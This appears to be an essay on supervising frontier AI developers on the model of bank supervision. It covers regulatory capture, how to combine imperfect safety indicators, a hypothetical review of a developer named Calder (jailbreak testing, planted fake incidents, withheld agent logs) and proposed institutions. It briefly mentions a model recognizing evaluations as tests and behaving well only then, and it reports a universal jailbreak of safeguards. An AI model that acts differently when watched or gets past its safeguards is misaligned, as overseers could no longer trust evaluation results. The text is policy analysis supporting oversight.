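Wills, who draws on bank supervision to argue for supervising AI developers, treats the lack of settled measures as a reason for flexible supervision. A fixed rule needs a definition of danger that will still make sense in two years. If the definition is wrong, companies can comply with the rule while the danger grows. Officials can do little about that until they change the rule, whereas supervisors can change their questions the same week.

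Discretion also makes supervision harder to game, because a developer can't easily prepare for a supervisor who may ask for an internal agent's logs, the model's written reasoning or a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Supervisors would normally start by checking how the developer manages risk, then investigate further where something looked odd, perhaps by trying to repeat a surprising test result. Only a few American companies work at the frontier, so the government could afford a dedicated team for each.

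Wills would also give supervisors power to delay a release, require changes to it or reverse it.

Banking only partly supports this argument. Tarullo describes modern bank supervision as a way to stop banks from undermining the trade-off between lending and safety that detailed rules already set. Before those rules existed, in the 1960s for example, supervisors effectively made that trade-off themselves, bank by bank.

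Like those earlier examiners, AI supervisors would have to decide how much risk to accept as well as whether a company was exceeding it. That is a lot to leave to civil servants. Even if legislators can't set a numerical limit, they could at least specify which harms matter most and how cautious supervisors should be when the evidence is unclear.

### Capture, unequal treatment, courts and delay

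Supervisors may become too friendly with a company because they hope for a job there or come to see things its way, and this is harder to detect without a number. Outsiders can see that something is wrong when supervisors leave a bank open with a capital ratio of 1%, but they may never learn that supervisors accepted a poor explanation from an AI developer in a private meeting.

Wills suggests several remedies for capture from finance, including rotating staff, making them wait some years before joining a company they supervised, and appointing someone to argue the opposite case. These reduce the incentives for capture but don't reveal it. In American banking, the public usually learns in detail how a bank was supervised only after it fails. If the failure caused a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, an inspector general must investigate. For AI, an inspector could review a random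 sample of supervisory decisions each year, including those not followed by an incident, and publish the findings after a delay.

Two teams may also treat similar companies differently. Bank supervisors check for this with horizontal reviews, which compare several banks on one subject. AI supervisors could also give two teams the same anonymized file. If one team would allow a release and the other would block it, their superiors would know that the outcome depended on which team was assigned.

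Courts are a more serious problem. American agencies must show that their orders aren't arbitrary, and Tarullo reports that banks have tried to curb supervision by arguing that it is. But courts have not always required a number. For decades, some relied on a description of unsafe practices that John Horne, a federal official, gave Congress in 1966. It covered conduct that was contrary to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and could lead to abnormal risk or loss.

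AI developers have few generally accepted standards, so a supervisor would need to publish some before relying on similar language. The wording about consequences also matters. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people. A law that covered abnormal risk would apply to this model, but one limited to likely harm wouldn't, because the attack is unlikely in any given year.

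The remaining objection is that officials without a number will lack grounds to act early, but even officials with numbers have found this hard. In January 2006 the bank agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property, and members of both parties in Congress complained that it would hurt growth. Within a few years more than 500 banks had failed, many after large losses on such loans.

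Resistance to restrictions is likely to be strongest when business is booming. Tarullo cites a 2026 study of confidential bank records that found examiners become more permissive during expansions. AI supervisors would face the same pressure from companies, investors and users who like the products. Supervisors would have a better chance of acting in time if they had announced beforehand which results would lead to which restrictions.

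### How to combine imperfect indicators

Averaging the available indicators would be a mistake because a good average can hide one very low score. A model that scores 9 out of 10 on four safety measures and 1 on the fifth averages 7.4, even if the fifth measure concerns biological weapons.

A better rule would let supervisors tighten the requirements after one seriously bad result on any indicator, but require more than one good result to relax them. Supervisors should treat capability tests the same way.

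Such a rule would produce false alarms. Suppose a supervisor uses five independent indicators, each of which wrongly signals danger for 5% of safe models and correctly signals it for 60% of dangerous ones:

| Rule | Safe models restricted | Dangerous models caught |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 5% | 60% |
| Any of the five | 23% | 99% |
| Any of the five, confirmed by repeating the test | 1% | 89% |

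Repeating a test spares most safe models but misses a tenth of the dangerous ones the supervisor would otherwise have caught. The supervisor could apply restrictions as soon as an indicator signals danger and lift them if a repeat test does not confirm the danger and other evidence supports lifting them. The figures also assume that errors are independent. If a model recognizes all five tests as tests and behaves well in each, the true detection rate could be far below 99%.

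When indicators conflict, the developer should have to explain why. Suppose a model becomes much more capable while reported incidents fall by half. The developer may have improved its safeguards, run fewer risky tests or stopped noticing incidents. Each of these would leave different records, so the supervisor can check the developer's explanation. Until it has done so, the supervisor should base its requirements on the more worrying indicator.

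Developers will sometimes withhold data, occasionally for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets. Supervisors could offer to inspect sensitive material on the developer's premises. If the developer still refuses, supervisors could score the missing item at the cautious end of its plausible range, as Mehta does with autonomy and reach. But if that score isn't cautious enough, the developer benefits from withholding the data, as it would if supervisors assumed an agent could reach 100 internal systems when it could actually reach 1,000.

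### One developer under review

Suppose a developer called Calder wants to release a new model. Its supervisor has published a list of triggers and has a small team that follows the company all year. The team starts with five pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Doubled since the last full review | Order new tests |
| Virology test, with a trigger at 0.80 | 0.76, with an error of 0.06 either way | Treat the trigger as met |
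| Attack on the safeguards | Outsiders find a universal jailbreak in 9 hours | Require a repair and a new attack |
| Reported incidents | 2 this quarter, down from 6 | Ask for an explanation |
| Internal research agent | Calder withholds the logs | Assume the widest access it could have |

Calder objects that 0.76 is below the trigger. The supervisor replies that the published rule uses the upper end of the error range, which is 0.82. Calder can pay for a larger test that cuts the error to 0.03, which would lower the upper end to 0.79 if the score stayed the same. That would help, but Calder would still need another kind of evidence, such as a laboratory trial with beginners, before removing the protections.

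Calder credits better training for the fall in incidents. The team checks by planting 50 fake incidents in the company's logs. Calder's staff find 20, down from 40 in the previous review. Correcting for these detection rates gives about 5 real incidents this quarter and 7.5 last quarter, and with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance.

Interviews then reveal that two of the five people who monitored the logs have moved to product work and that the team has had no leader since spring. These staffing gaps explain why the incident count can't be trusted, and none of the tests would have shown them. Under a strict version of Bowman's approach, they might have been treated only as an observation.

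Meanwhile, Calder fixes the flaw that allowed the jailbreak. A second team attacks for 60 hours without success. By the 3/n rule, the supervisor can be 95% confident that a break-in would take at least 20 hours on average. This is an improvement, but the supervisor doesn't treat it as proof that the safeguards will hold.

The supervisor allows a release to vetted customers with the biology protections switched on. A public release must wait until Calder's staff can find at least 40 of 50 newly planted incidents. Until Calder opens its logs for inspection, the research agent needs a person's approval to change training code. Supervisors will check the repairs themselves instead of leaving that to Calder's own auditors. Barr criticized a plan to let internal auditors at some banks confirm that their bank had fixed its problems.

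The supervisor writes down the reasons for its decision, including which evidence would have changed it. Calder can use that record to appeal, and an inspector can later use it to compare the decision with those about other developers. The decision may still be wrong. If the model is harmless, Calder loses some months of sales, and if nobody tested for the model's main danger, the conditions may not help.

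### The institutions on offer

As of December 2026, no American body could carry out the whole of this review. Several proposals would supply parts of it.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a body for AI modeled on FINRA, the private organization that oversees American securities brokers, and the White House has considered the idea. FINRA's members fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI version could pay salaries closer to the industry's, write common tests and update them faster than a government department could. But FINRA works with standardized records of trades, and AI has no equivalent, so the new body would have to create its own tests. The companies funding it would have an interest in keeping those tests easy to pass. A public agency should therefore approve them and be able to run its own.

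New York's new office will be part of the same regulator as the state's bank supervisors, so its AI staff could learn from colleagues who are used to working with confidential files and incomplete evidence. At first they will mainly have developers' safety documents and incident reports, so much of their early work would be checking whether those are complete and comparable. To do a review like Calder's, they would also need to test models and interview developers' staff.

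The Long-Term Stock Exchange, an American exchange for companies that want patient investors, has addressed the problem in a filing of its own. Exchanges generally influence companies through their listing conditions. An exchange could ask for incident counts in a common format or an outside check on safety claims, which would make companies easier to compare. It could not impose these conditions on a developer that stayed private or listed elsewhere, and investors would care most about dangers that could cost them money.

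Amodei's embedded evaluators would have the best access to the evidence. They could watch tests, read raw results and notice a missing team leader without waiting for an annual report. They could also work out which measures are useful before anyone writes them into law. But Anthropic admits them by choice, and other developers don't have to do the same. The evaluators' findings would matter more if they also went to a public supervisor with the power to delay a release.

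These proposals have critics on the left and the right. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, published a critique with the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, in September 2026. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the company and burden its smaller rivals.

Sacks's charge points to a real conflict of interest, though it doesn't show that the dangers are invented. Unlike a start-up, a large developer can afford a permanent team of evaluators. Limiting full supervision to companies with the most capable models would spare most start-ups that expense. The leading companies could still steer the tests toward dangers they already handle well, so people with no stake in those companies should decide what the tests cover.
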